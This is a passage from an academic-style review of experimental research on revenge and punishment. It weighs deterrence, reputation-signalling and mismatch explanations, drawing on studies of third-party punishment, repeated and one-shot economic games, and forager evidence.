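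Probably little of this carries over to revenge. Someone who pays to punish a wrong against a stranger shows that she cares about how people treat one another, whereas someone who pays to punish a wrong against himself mainly shows that he minds being wronged. That could persuade other people to leave him alone, but it gives them little reason to trust him with money. The signalling account therefore competes with deterrence most strongly in explaining third-party punishment. It explains less about Brown's humiliated bargainers or the Swiss students whose scores stopped paying once punishment was impossible.

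A broader objection, which applies to victims as well, is that anger and a general concern for reputation could explain the behavior attributed to a revenge system. The critics who raised it note that people also give more to charity and show more shame when others are watching. Experimental games support the point about giving. In a 1994 experiment that Kurzban and colleagues describe, most players who could share money with a stranger gave nothing when they knew that the experimenter would not find out, which is less than people usually give in that game.

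One way to test the objection is to look at audiences that would think better of someone for holding back. If concern for reputation is general, such audiences should reduce punishment. Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock reported something like this in *Sober second thought* (1998). They made participants angry about one incident and then asked them to judge people in unrelated cases of negligence. The leftover anger made participants more punitive, but it had less influence on those who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. People who expect to explain themselves have to think about what the listener will find reasonable. The experiment shows that more observers do not always mean more punishment, but it leaves open whether accountability would calm a victim, because these participants were not avenging anything and gave up nothing by being harsh.

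Jordan and Nour Kteily studied the opposite worry, that wanting to impress others makes people punish without finding out whether the target deserves it. In the four studies of *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (2023), more than 10,000 Americans decided whether to sign petitions calling for someone's punishment over a politically charged issue. Before deciding, they could read an article arguing against the petition. Members of their own party then evaluated them. These evaluators knew nothing about what the participant had done, only whether they had signed, or both whether they had signed and whether they had read the article.

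Evaluators thought better of people who signed, and people signed more when evaluators would know. Some signers had not read the opposing article, so visibility also led more people to punish without looking. But evaluators preferred people who had read the article before punishing, and participants read it more often when evaluators would know that too. Careless punishment was a by-product of a general incentive to punish, not a way of seeming especially committed.

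*Punitive but discerning* finds a similar pattern in cases where the guilt of the accused or the fairness of the penalty is unclear. Democrats and Republicans read about such cases and predicted how a punisher would look to others. They expected punishing to look better when the person clearly deserved it, but on average they expected it to look good in the doubtful cases too. Sometimes even participants who had moral doubts about the punishment expected this. In a second set of studies, participants could donate 30 cents to help organisers hold someone accountable. For Democrats this was an accused biologist, and for Republicans it was a dean accused of discriminating against men. In the public condition, another player would learn of the donation before deciding how much of a dollar to share with the participant. In the private condition, the other player would not learn of it. The prospect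 of a good reputation could lead participants to support punishment whose merits were doubtful, but they remained sensitive to those merits.

These results show that an audience can increase punishment even when deterrence is out of the question, since the people watching were potential judges or partners whom the participants had no reason to fear. That gives the signalling account some support. The preference for punishers who look first is weaker evidence for it, because deterrence also requires discernment. If someone punishes the guilty and the innocent alike, nobody has a reason to stay innocent.

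### Do uninvolved witnesses punish at all?

All of this assumes that there is some third-party punishment for an audience to increase. Many researchers have gone further and argued that people punish altruistically, which means paying to punish on behalf of strangers with no prospect of any return, even indirectly. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically*, dispute this. (Two of them also proposed the deterrence account of revenge, and a finding that victims punish while bystanders don't would suit it well.)

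They object to several features of the standard third-party game. The third player can do nothing except punish, so anyone who is confused, bored or eager to take part can only err by punishing too much. The victim usually sees the outcome, so even "anonymous" third parties have an audience. The third player often has to state in advance how much she would deduct for each possible transfer, from generous to selfish. She can infer from such a list that her answers should vary, and she has to predict her feelings about something that has not happened. Finally, researchers had relied on participants' reports that they would be angry, without checking whether they were really envious of the player who came out ahead.

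Their own experiment removed all of these features. Each of 315 students at the University of Miami sat alone at a computer and believed that two other people were playing over the network, although a script made the other players' choices. Everyone started with $5. In the first round, one player either took $4 from another or left the money alone, and the student was either the player whose money was at stake or a witness. In the second round, everyone received another $5, and the student could give money to the player who had made that decision, do nothing, or pay to take money away from him, at a quarter of the amount taken. The third player was absent from this round and would not see what happened.

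Of the 61 victims, 21 paid to punish, and 13 of them took away at least $4, enough to cancel the offender's gain. Eleven of the 65 witnesses punished, but only 2 took that much, and as a group the witnesses did not punish significantly. After controlling for envy, victims were also angrier than people the first player had treated fairly, scoring 1.28 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 5. Witnesses were hardly angrier after seeing the theft than after seeing fair treatment (0.53 against 0.41), although they rated the theft as just as unfair and wrong as the victims did. They were, however, more envious. When Pedersen and colleagues gave another 45 witnesses $9 at the start, so that the thief no longer ended up richer than them, the envy shrank, and these witnesses did not punish significantly either.

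Pedersen and colleagues treat $4 as the threshold for effective deterrence, since anything less leaves the offender with a profit. But $4 was also the size of the loss, so victims who wanted to inflict an equal loss would have chosen the same amount. Revenge could also have served as a deterrent without a third player watching, because the offender would see it and students did not know how many rounds there would be. The experiment shows that being the victim makes a large difference to whether people punish when there are no onlookers, but it doesn't show why victims punished.

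The claim about witnesses also needs qualifying, because 11 of the 65 (17 percent) did punish. Pedersen and colleagues accept that a much larger sample might have revealed mild punishment, which they think envy would explain. They also changed many things at once and say they cannot tell which of the usual features inflates punishment. They mention an earlier experiment by Almenberg and colleagues that let third parties reward as well as punish. Third parties still punished people who gave nothing by a small amount, though they stated their choices in advance and knew that these might never take effect.

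To test whether people mispredict their own reactions, Pedersen and colleagues described the same game to other people and asked them to imagine playing it. Among 538 people recruited online, 16 percent of those who imagined witnessing the theft said they would take away at least $4, compared with the 3 percent who did so in the laboratory. They also predicted about three times as much anger as real witnesses reported. A second sample of 394 students overestimated the anger by nearly as much, but their predictions about punishment were more accurate, with 6 percent saying they would take $4 or more. So people reliably overestimate how angry a wrong against a stranger would make them, but it is less certain that they overestimate how much they would punish it.

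Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough returned to the question in *The unresponsive avenger* (2018), using insults instead of money. Across five experiments, participants insulted by a stranger became angry and punished him. Participants who saw a friend insulted did the same, though to a lesser degree. Those who saw a stranger insulted became somewhat angry but punished the insulter in only one of the five experiments, where they may have done so to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders. The result for friends fits McCullough and colleagues' definition of revenge, which covers harm to people in whom the avenger has a stake.

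In private, with other options available and no list of hypothetical offences to work through, most uninvolved people leave the wrongdoer alone. When someone will find out, more of them punish and they punish harder. This extra punishment is good evidence of what people do for the sake of appearances, but it reveals little about vengeance, because people feel so little anger on a stranger's behalf for an audience to intensify. Kurzban and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2007, when they compared their results with Bolton and Zwick's. They suggested that punishing one's own offender is a strong taste that hardly depends on observers and may come from dealing repeatedly with the same people, while third-party punishment is a weak taste that owes more to reputation. The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies used different games and different stakes.

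Self-protection may be another reason why some third parties punish without an audience. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) propose that people see the mistreatment of someone else as a warning about how the wrongdoer will treat them. They question the popular view that third-party punishment exists to keep group members contributing, even when punishing leaves the punisher worse off. In their experiments, third parties who did not know how the wrongdoer would treat them personally inferred it from how he had treated others, and the worse they expected it to be, the more they punished. When they did know, they based their punishment on that knowledge instead. On their account, a bystander punishes to deter the wrongdoer from mistreating her, so whether she will have to deal with him herself should matter more to her than who is watching.

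## Experiments that vary whether the parties will meet again

A victim who expects to deal with the wrongdoer again has a reason to deter him if retaliation would change how he behaves. If it wouldn't, *d* in the earlier inequality is zero, and a longer future adds nothing to the value of revenge. This section therefore looks first at how retaliation affects later conduct, and then at whether people retaliate more when they expect another encounter.

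### What retaliation does to later conduct

In an experiment by Diamond (1977), which McCullough and colleagues describe, male undergraduates wrote an essay that an accomplice of the experimenter harshly criticised. The men came back 24 hours later and gave the critic what they believed were ten electric shocks, choosing the strength of each. Half of the men expected to change places with the critic afterwards and receive shocks themselves. Those who did not expect this gave stronger shocks.

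McCullough and colleagues correctly cite this experiment as evidence that the risk of retaliation deters aggression. But the aggression it deterred was itself revenge, since the men were shocking someone who had insulted them. So the experiment also shows that a victim may retaliate less when the encounter will continue, because the offender will have a chance to strike back. The earlier model represents this risk of a counter-attack as *r*.

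The possibility of retaliation also changes how people share money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. Dividers typically give away about 28 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Andreoni and colleagues (2003) let the second player pay one unit to take five from the divider, and dividers again gave more. They gave still more when the second player could also reward them.

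These comparisons show that people respond to a threat of punishment within a single encounter. Revenge has the harder task of persuading the offender that the same victim will retaliate next time. Molm (1997) studied this in pairs who negotiated across 250 consecutive trials. In each trial, a player could reward the partner, withhold the reward, or punish. Pairs who retaliated against punishment more often also rewarded each other more, and the partner who retaliated more often received more of the benefit. Punishing a partner for withholding rewards was also associated with more rewards from that partner, but punishment that did not depend on the partner's previous move was associated with fewer.

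Molm's result fits the deterrence account well, because an offender can learn to avoid punishment only if the punishment depends on what he does. But the result is only an association. The players themselves decided how often to retaliate, and pairs who responded closely to each other's moves may have cooperated more for that reason alone.

More recent experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* suggest that people also care whether good behaviour will protect them. When third parties could make money by punishing, other players cooperated less, even before they had been punished. Only a rule change that let third parties punish unfair offers but not fair ones prevented the decline.

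Other experiments found little benefit from punishing. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had strong players meet weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment did not make this more likely. A follow-up by the same team, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), notes that in many two-player games, people who punish finish with less than people who don't. These games leave out onlookers, so they may underestimate what a punisher gains in dealings with other people. But they are a problem for the simplest deterrence account, in which punishers gain more than they lose because the offender behaves better afterwards.

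Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, proposed that the effect of aggression depends on how easily its target can become stronger. In their game, two players compete for 50 points by choosing to challenge or defer. If only one challenges, the challenger gets all 50. If both defer, each gets 15. If both challenge, the winner gets 50 and the loser loses 100, so a fight between equals has an average payoff of −25 for each. A player therefore does better to defer to someone who is sure to challenge, and to challenge someone who is sure to defer. In each round, players can also pay for extra strength, which raises their chance of beating a weaker opponent from 50 to 75 percent.

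Students played 35 rounds against five partners, meeting each partner once every five rounds. A computer script made the partners' choices, and the screen showed students what each partner had done the last time they met.

| Price of extra strength | Chance of challenging a partner who deferred last time | Chance of challenging a partner who challenged last time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 points (first experiment) | 58% | 46% |
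| 25 points (first experiment) | 73% | 70% |
| 25 points (second experiment) | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points (second experiment) | 85% | 70% |

Aggression deterred students when strength was expensive or cheap, but the differences at the middle price were not statistically significant. Benard and colleagues had expected students to strike back when strength was cheap, but this did not happen. Instead, students became much bolder towards partners who had deferred, so an aggressive partner benefited mainly by not looking like an easy target. Aggression can also make an opponent more dangerous, since at the middle price students bought strength more often against aggressive partners (37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent, in the second experiment).

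The scripted partners mostly followed a fixed pattern of challenging or deferring, whatever the student had done to them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a record of aggression deters people than that retaliation does.

### More cooperation does not mean more punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; final version 2000), Fehr and Gächter compared groups that stayed together with groups whose members changed each round. Players punished free riders heavily even when they could not profit from doing so, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. The opportunity to punish raised contributions in both kinds of group, but the fixed groups came closer to full cooperation.

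The fixed groups' higher contributions show only that the threat of punishment worked better there, perhaps because free riders knew they would face the same people in the next round. Contributions measure how potential offenders respond to the prospect of meeting again. To learn whether people also punish more when they expect to meet again, we have to look at how much they punish offenders.

The total amount of punishment can mislead too. Suppose players fine every free rider $3, whether or not they will meet him again. If one player in 20 free rides in the fixed groups and one in four does in the changing groups, the average fine per player is 15 cents in the fixed groups and 75 cents in the changing ones. Someone who saw only the totals would think people punish strangers five times as much, although they fine every free rider the same amount. A fair comparison has to use offences of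 the same size.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The long-run benefits of punishment*, had groups play for either 10 or 50 rounds. Over 10 rounds, punishment increased contributions, but its costs outweighed the gains. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish were clearly better off than groups that could not, because they went on cooperating and seldom needed to punish.

This supports the model's prediction that deterrence is worth more when the future is longer, at least for the group as a whole. It doesn't show that players punished harder because they had 50 rounds ahead of them. Testing that would require comparing how harshly players in the two conditions punished equally selfish people in the first few rounds, before the groups developed different habits.

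### Whether victims respond to the prospect of another meeting

O'Gorman, Wilson and Miller (2005), in *Altruistic punishing and helping differ in sensitivity to relatedness*, studied would-be punishers by asking 470 students to imagine belonging to an investment club whose ten members had each agreed to contribute $1,000. The member who kept the books had secretly contributed only $200, altered the records, and received $2,160 too much. Some students read that everybody would stay in the same town, some that the cheat was moving away, and some that they themselves were. The other members were cousins, friends or strangers.

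The students' anger averaged 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, and their desire to punish the cheat averaged 6.1. Neither rating depended significantly on who was moving. In a second experiment, with 406 students and a theft of only $200, the prospect of meeting again also had no significant effect on punishing.

General deterrence cannot easily explain this. If the cheat leaves town, a student may still want to punish to deter the members who stay. But a student who is leaving has little to fear from the cheat or the other members, so she has little reason to punish for her own protection. She might want to protect friends or cousins who stay behind, but the relationship between the members did not make a significant difference either.

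The students had not overlooked the information. In the second experiment, some of them read instead about a club member who had been counting on the profits to pay for emergency medical bills. Their willingness to help a stranger averaged 7.1 if they were likely to meet again and 4.8 if they were not, and their sympathy averaged 7.1 and 5.6. Expecting to meet again had no significant overall effect on how much money they offered. They offered a stranger $434 if they expected to meet again and $176 otherwise, but offered a cousin slightly less if they expected to meet again.

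How strongly the result for punishment counts against calibration depends on the measure. The first experiment had roughly 155 students in each of its three moving conditions, so it would probably have detected a difference of three-quarters of a point in the desire to punish. It is much weaker evidence about what students would give up to punish. They said they would pay $421 on average, but the standard deviation was $2,140, so the experiment could easily have missed even a doubling of the average. It is also easy to want someone punished when you don't have to pay for it. Students might have thought harder about whether they would see the cheat again if they had been spending their own money.

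O'Gorman and colleagues suggest that people treat a rule against stealing as unconditional and helping as voluntary. On this view, moving to another town does not excuse the theft, and a retributivist would agree. Their results are the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that the wish to punish does not depend on the future, although they concern only imagined wrongs.

*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) used a real-money game in which the same two players always met twice. In the first round, a student could entrust money to a partner. If the partner took an unfair share, the student could pay to punish him. In the first experiment, the student paid 30 cents to take $1.20 away from the partner. In the second round they swapped roles, and the partner trusted the student, who could then cooperate or defect. A computer script again played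 the partners.

Students punished 47 percent of defectors in the first experiment and 64 percent in the second. The odds that a student would cooperate with a defector in the second round were 11 to 13 times higher if the student had punished him. Students were about as likely to cooperate with a defector they had punished as with a partner who had cooperated from the start. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people use punishment to bargain with someone they intend to keep dealing with, and otherwise give up on him.

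The wish for revenge alone could also produce this result, with some students taking revenge immediately and others waiting. A student who had let the first offence pass could get even by defecting in the second round, and would usually make money by doing so. Students who had already punished their partner had less reason to want revenge. Krasnow and colleagues also did not run a version without a second round, so their experiments cannot show whether having one made students punish more.

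Students also did not punish a defector more often if he had a worse record. It made no significant difference whether he had earlier defected against someone else or against the student. A person calibrating punishment to its likely effect could reasonably punish a habitual cheat more, because he may be more likely to mistreat them again, or less, because he may be harder to reform.

*Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence for aiming. Its first experiment confirmed that how someone treats a stranger is a guide to how he will treat you. Players who gave less to one person also tended to put less weight on the welfare of another (a correlation of 0.43). Bystanders' guesses about how much a player valued them predicted how much they punished him, but their guesses about how much he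 valued the other person predicted it equally well. This experiment therefore could not separate self-protection from concern for the victim.

The second experiment did separate them. A player gave each of several people either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. Some potential punishers learned how he had treated both them and one other person. His treatment of them had a large effect on how much they punished. The effect of his treatment of the other person was about a seventh as large and not statistically significant. Krasnow and colleagues' claim that people who have both pieces of information ignore how others were treated is a little too strong, since a non-significant effect may still be real, but the difference in size is hard to dismiss.

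So people punish mainly for wrongs done to themselves. We would expect this if punishment protects the punisher, but also if people simply resent being treated badly. Everyone in these experiments was anonymous and played only once, and Krasnow and colleagues did not vary whether the players would meet again. The investment-club study remains the more direct test of whether people punish less once they know they will never meet the wrongdoer again.

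### Relationships worth keeping

Expecting a longer future together can also make revenge less attractive, because the victim has more to lose by driving the offender away. Arai points out in *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* that punishment can deter cheats, but that looking punitive may also drive away other people who would have cooperated.

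Burnette and colleagues (2012), in *Forgiveness results from integrating information about relationship value and exploitation risk*, studied together how much the victim stands to gain from the offender in future (relationship value) and how likely the offender is to wrong the victim again (exploitation risk). People forgave most when the relationship was valuable and the risk was low.

This is what McCullough and colleagues' theory predicts. Telling someone that she will see an offender every day for a year may raise both the value of the relationship and the risk that he will harm her again, so if revenge stays the same, the two effects could have cancelled out.

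However, the result is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. Forgiving is not quite the opposite of retaliating, since a victim can stay resentful and do nothing. More importantly, an offender who seems unlikely to do it again often seems less blameworthy too, perhaps because he apologised or acted out of character. A retributivist would go easier on him because he seems less blameworthy, without thinking about the future.

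To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to vary the offender's opportunity to do harm while keeping his character the same. Suppose two employees steal the same amount from a colleague, for the same reason, and neither is sorry. One will go on working beside her, and the other has been transferred abroad. If neither has anything else to offer her, deterrence predicts more revenge against the one who stays, while desert predicts equal revenge. Equal revenge would count against calibration, and more revenge against the one who is leaving would be even stronger evidence against it, unless she was afraid that the one who stayed would retaliate.

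The investment club comes close to this design, because moving to another town does not make the cheat any less guilty. Relationship value might have hidden an effect of deterrence there among friends and cousins, who have a lot to lose by falling out. That explanation is less convincing for strangers who know nothing about each other except that one of them is a thief. A defender of the deterrence account would have to show that students still saw the thief as a valuable future partner, which O'Gorman and colleagues did not measure.

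### Announced last rounds

Repeated games in which players know which round is the last also test whether punishment is calibrated to deter. Punishing someone after that round cannot affect how he treats the punisher later in the game, so a player who punished only to earn more in future rounds would not punish then.

Fehr and Gächter's players knew how many rounds they would play. In the fixed groups that could punish, contributions stayed high to the end, but without punishment they fell as the end approached. Selfish players had a reason to contribute in the last round only if they expected others to punish them for keeping their money, even though the punishers would gain nothing by it. They seem to have believed that their partners wanted to punish for its own sake.

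The threat of punishment is effective because players believe it will be carried out even in the last round. If everybody knew that punishment would stop in the last round, selfish players would free ride in it. Nobody would then need to behave well in the second-to-last round to protect the last one, and cooperation would unravel back to the first round. A desire for revenge that persists to the end of the game prevents this. McCullough and colleagues mention a similar argument from international relations, that a country that wants to deter attacks must show it will retaliate even in the closing stages of a war.

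Last-round punishment is compatible with vengeance having a deterrent function, but it is evidence against vengeance being finely calibrated to deter. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people punish the same offence less in the last round than in earlier ones. If they don't, they are not adjusting to what they have been told about future rounds. If they punish somewhat less, part of the earlier punishment was probably strategic and the rest was not.

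Even this comparison is complicated by the fact that the offender can't hit back after the last round. A victim who wanted revenge earlier but feared the consequences can now take it safely. Diamond's experiment shows how much this can matter. The men who expected no further turn were in effect playing an announced last round, and they gave the stronger shocks. An experiment on last rounds therefore has to make counter-attacks impossible in every round, so that the effect of losing deterrent value can be separated from the effect of being safe from retaliation.

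## Experiments with anonymous strangers who never meet again

In an anonymous one-shot game, players never interact again and have no audience, so people who retaliated only when it benefited them would never retaliate.

### Punishment in changing groups

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made this puzzle famous in 2002 with an experiment on 240 students, which followed up their comparison of fixed and changing groups. Groups of four played the public goods game. The experimenters formed new groups after every round so that no two players met twice. Players learned nothing about what their new partners had done before.

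In some rounds, students could punish anyone in their group by paying 1 unit of money to take 3 from that person. Over six such rounds, 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once. About three-quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. Contributions rose from round to round when students could punish and fell when they could not (Macmillan's textbook chart, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*).

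Elster (2005) explains why Fehr calls this altruistic punishment. If A punishes B for free riding, and B then behaves better towards C in a later game, C gains from a punishment that only A paid for. "Altruistic" describes who pays and who gains, not the punisher's motive, which Fehr and Gächter thought was anger at the free riders.

Most of this punishment was revenge by the plain definition, because the free rider had cost the punisher money too. That makes the experiment more relevant to vengeance than games in which a bystander punishes. Envy may account for some of the punishment, since each unit spent on punishing a free rider narrows the gap between him and the punisher by 2 units. But neither envy nor anger explains why people have a motive that loses them money here.

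### The mismatch hypothesis

*Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) reports that biologists and evolutionary psychologists often say the punishers are making a mistake. Applied to revenge, the argument is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where they met the same people repeatedly and reputations spread. Someone who let offences pass invited more of them, so natural selection favoured people who retaliated. Encounters with strangers who would never return were too rare for selection to produce a way of suppressing the anger. On this account, students in the laboratory have inherited this psychology and retaliate even when they are anonymous and will never meet the other person again.

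This is the mismatch hypothesis, and the deterrence account depends heavily on it. McCullough and colleagues need it, or something like it, to explain why people take revenge on strangers they will never see again. It also implies that if one-shot encounters stay common, people who punish in them at a loss to themselves should slowly become less common relative to people who don't.

Its main rival when the debate began was cultural group selection, the idea that groups with norms of cooperating and punishing cheats did better than other groups, so their norms spread. Hagen and Hammerstein critically reviewed that explanation in *Game theory and human evolution* (2006) and concluded that the experiments reveal the limits of two models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists assume without stating. The psychologist Price, reviewing books on the subject, reports a similar objection,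 that behaviour that loses money in a game need not have been a losing strategy for our ancestors, because the games look nothing like the settings in which our ancestors cooperated.

I.e. the fact that punishing a stranger loses money today is not evidence that selection ever favoured punishing at a loss.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Fehr and Henrich think the mismatch hypothesis is wrong. They argue that if the human mind were not sensitive to the difference between one-shot and repeated encounters, people would behave in roughly the same way in both, but they don't.

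Their best evidence comes from an experiment that Fehr ran with Urs Fischbacher. Responders played ten ultimatum games, each against a new proposer. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past. In the other, they could see which offers she had accepted and refused, so refusing a low offer now could bring her better offers later. The same people played in both conditions. When their record became visible, 82 percent of responders immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept, and none lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

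This result is also some of the best evidence that victims calibrate retaliation to its deterrent value. The wrong and the cost of refusing stayed the same, and the people who saw the refusals would later decide how to treat the responder. Responders reacted too quickly to have learned by trial and error that a tough record pays. But they may have reasoned that it would, so the result doesn't show that they have a specialised system for revenge.

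Fehr and Henrich's other examples are weaker on this point. About 80 percent of 172 students said that being cheated by a long-term partner would make them much angrier than being cheated by a stranger. But cheating by a long-term partner is also a betrayal, and a retributivist would expect more anger at a worse wrong. Players punished and rewarded less as soon as the experimenters made both five times as expensive. This shows that players responded to the cost, but it doesn't show that they considered whether they would meet again.

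Responders also refuse less often when refusing is unlikely to hurt the proposer. Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Fehr let several responders compete for a single offer, so that the proposer lost his money only if all of them refused. A lone responder refused an offer of 20 percent with a probability of 0.8, but with five responders the probability fell to 0.15. The drop came entirely from what responders expected of each other, and those who thought that everyone else would refuse refused as readily as a lone responder. This suggests that revenge is not a blind reflex. It doesn't show whether the motive is deterrence or retribution, since either kind of avenger wants the punishment to reach its target.

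To check whether players believe what experimenters tell them, Fehr and Henrich questioned 120 people after a series of anonymous one-shot public goods games. Ninety-six percent said they had assumed that they would meet new people in every round and that nobody would learn who they were.

A defender of the mismatch hypothesis can accept that figure, because people can believe a statement without their feelings adjusting to it. Siblings who know about contraception, for example, still feel disgust at the idea of sex with each other. Fehr and Henrich discuss a similar case, in which people who had just eaten some fudge refused to eat more of it in the shape of feces, although they had watched the experimenter make it. They reply that most people would eat it for a fairly small payment, perhaps $20. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the mismatch hypothesis much, because the hypothesis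 requires only that the feeling persist despite the knowledge, not that it override every other consideration.

The better reply to Fehr and Henrich is that they attack too crude a version of the hypothesis. Cues that an encounter is one-shot were never completely reliable. A mind that evolved to cope with this uncertainty would retaliate less when the cues pointed to a single meeting, but would not stop altogether. The responders in the ultimatum game behaved roughly this way. They demanded more when a reputation was at stake, and responders in ordinary one-shot games still reject low offers.

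### How often our ancestors met strangers

Fehr and Henrich anticipated this rejoinder and argue that it misunderstands the theory of repeated games. In that theory, cooperation pays only if the chance of another round is high enough. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn *c* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns *t* more than *c*. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. If *p* is the chance of another round, someone who always cooperates expects *c*/(1 − *p*). Someone who defects now expects *c* + *t* now and *d* in every later round, or *c* + *t* + *pd*/(1 − *p*) in all. Cooperating is better when

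*p* > *t*/(*c* − *d* + *t*)

With payoffs of $3 for joint cooperation, $1 for joint defection and $5 for cheating a cooperator, *t* is 2 and the threshold is one-half. If our ancestors often met people on both sides of this threshold, selection should have favoured those who could tell the difference. Someone who can see that cooperation isn't worthwhile when the chance of meeting again is 40 percent should easily see the same when the chance is zero.

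Foragers do seem to meet many strangers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, adults with grown children had an average of about 24 trading partners. Families under stress might travel 200 kilometres to stay with one of these partners, sharing water and meat with people they hardly knew. During a 1952 drought, seven groups converged on a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Aboriginal Australians had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

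These encounters were often one-shot, but few were anonymous. A visitor to a trading partner's camp had a host who knew him and would hear how he behaved. Someone who took an insult quietly at a crowded water hole did so in front of his own band. Fehr and Henrich's evidence therefore counts against the claim that our ancestors rarely met strangers, but much less against the claim that they were almost always observed.

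They also point out that captive monkeys and apes often live in unnaturally large groups without starting to cooperate by mistake. This seems like a weak objection, because animals that never evolved human-style cooperation with non-relatives have no such tendency to misapply.

A study by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner fits the mismatch hypothesis less well. She played the dictator and ultimatum games with Ju/'hoan people in the Kalahari, then followed what the players did with the money. According to the abstract reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours*, the players were stingy in the games and did not punish, but were generous and did punish in everyday life. If one-shot punishment comes from a psychology suited to small communities, people who live in such a community should be the most likely to punish in the game. Instead they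 treated the game as a different situation. This is evidence against mismatch and gives calibration some support, since the players retaliated only where it could benefit them. But they may simply have cared less about fairness in a game brought by an outsider.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, modeled the argument about uncertainty by simulating a population of agents who met in pairs, some only once and others repeatedly. The agents had imperfect cues about which kind of encounter they were in, and those that did well left more offspring.

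Such an agent can make two mistakes. It can take a one-shot encounter for a repeated one and help someone who will never return the favour, losing what it gave that one time. Or it can take a repeated encounter for a one-shot one, refuse to help, and lose all the benefits of a long relationship. Delton and colleagues found that, because the second loss is so much larger, selection produced agents that cooperated even when the cues suggested a single meeting.

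Delton and Krasnow (2014) illustrate this with a traveller at an airport who won't share a cab with a stranger because he reasonably assumes they will never meet again. The stranger turns out to be the head of a department, and the traveller loses a job. If they had never met again, sharing the cab would have been only a small mistake.

Suppose helping a stranger costs $1, and a lasting relationship with that stranger would bring benefits worth $20. Helping is then worth it whenever the chance of a relationship is above 5 percent. So a person can be nearly certain of never meeting the stranger again and still do better on average by being generous.

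One objection is that mistaking a repeated interaction for a one-shot encounter does less harm if partners are forgiving, because the relationship can recover from a bad start. Delton and colleagues replied that people can never be certain an encounter is one-shot, so selection should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation produces gains, whether or not partners forgive.

All of this concerns generosity and may not carry over to punishment, though the arithmetic looks similar. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by retaliating. In a repeated encounter, the offender will have ten more chances to do 3 units of harm, and retaliation lowers the likelihood that he takes each one by 50 percentage points. Retaliating then prevents an average of 15 units of harm in a repeated encounter and none in a one-shot encounter, so it is worthwhile on average once the chance of a repeated encounter exceeds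 about 7 percent.

But attacking a stranger by mistake may be dangerous. If he has a one-in-five chance of striking back and doing 10 units of damage, the expected loss from retaliating rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. Fehr and Henrich describe foragers who killed visitors for getting a ritual wrong, which suggests that the damage could be much worse. A victim also loses less by waiting than a potential friend does. If she lets the first offence pass and then finds that she has to live with the offender, she can retaliate after the second, having suffered one extra wrong. So the asymmetry that drives the simulation could be smaller for revenge, or even reversed. Settling this would take a simulation in which agents evolve a tendency to punish and their targets can fight back.

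High stakes are also a problem for the argument, because it works only when the mistake loses the player little. Fehr and Henrich cite an ultimatum game in Indonesia where players divided about three months' income, and say that stakes of this size make little or no difference to how people respond. A defender could reply that accepting a bad deal over a large sum also invites larger losses later, so the ratio between immediate and later losses stays the same. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument.

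Other researchers doubt that the model works even for generosity. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* (2014), rebuilt it with some help from Delton and Krasnow. He objects to its assumption that cooperating is the best choice in every repeated encounter. Repeated games have many stable outcomes, including some in which nobody cooperates, so he thinks people would do better to learn the local norm. Fehr and Henrich had raised the same objection to the mismatch hypothesis in general. The objection applies to revenge too, because retaliating against a repeat offender is useful only if people in that society back down in response.

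Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, dispute the usual reading of the model, that selection built a bias into the human mind. An agent can help at a 10 percent chance of a valuable relationship without misjudging the odds. They also call the model in its most general form "exceedingly flexible". This is a serious problem for using it to defend the deterrence account, because the model can produce generous or selfish agents depending on how common one-shot encounters were, how reliable the cues were and how much a relationship was worth, and nobody can measure these things for the human past.

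### Habits that carry over

*Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the remote past. In the uncertainty model, a person checks whether anyone is watching, concludes that probably nobody is, but acts as if someone were because a mistake would be harmful. Jordan and Rand think people often don't check at all. Checking takes effort, and people who seem to calculate before doing the right thing make a bad impression. Since reputation is at stake in most of daily life, it can be sensible to assume that it always is. Learning could produce this habit as easily as evolution could.

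Jordan and Rand used third-party punishment to test whether people carry their concern for reputation into anonymous settings. Jordan had earlier found that punishing a selfish person is a weaker sign of trustworthiness when the punisher has also had a chance to help someone. If concern for reputation carries over, a chance to help should reduce punishment even when nobody will see either act. Jordan and Rand give the example of a woman who misses an office collection for the homeless because of a meeting, then sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. They expect her to be angrier, and more likely to tell him off, than if she had been able to donate.

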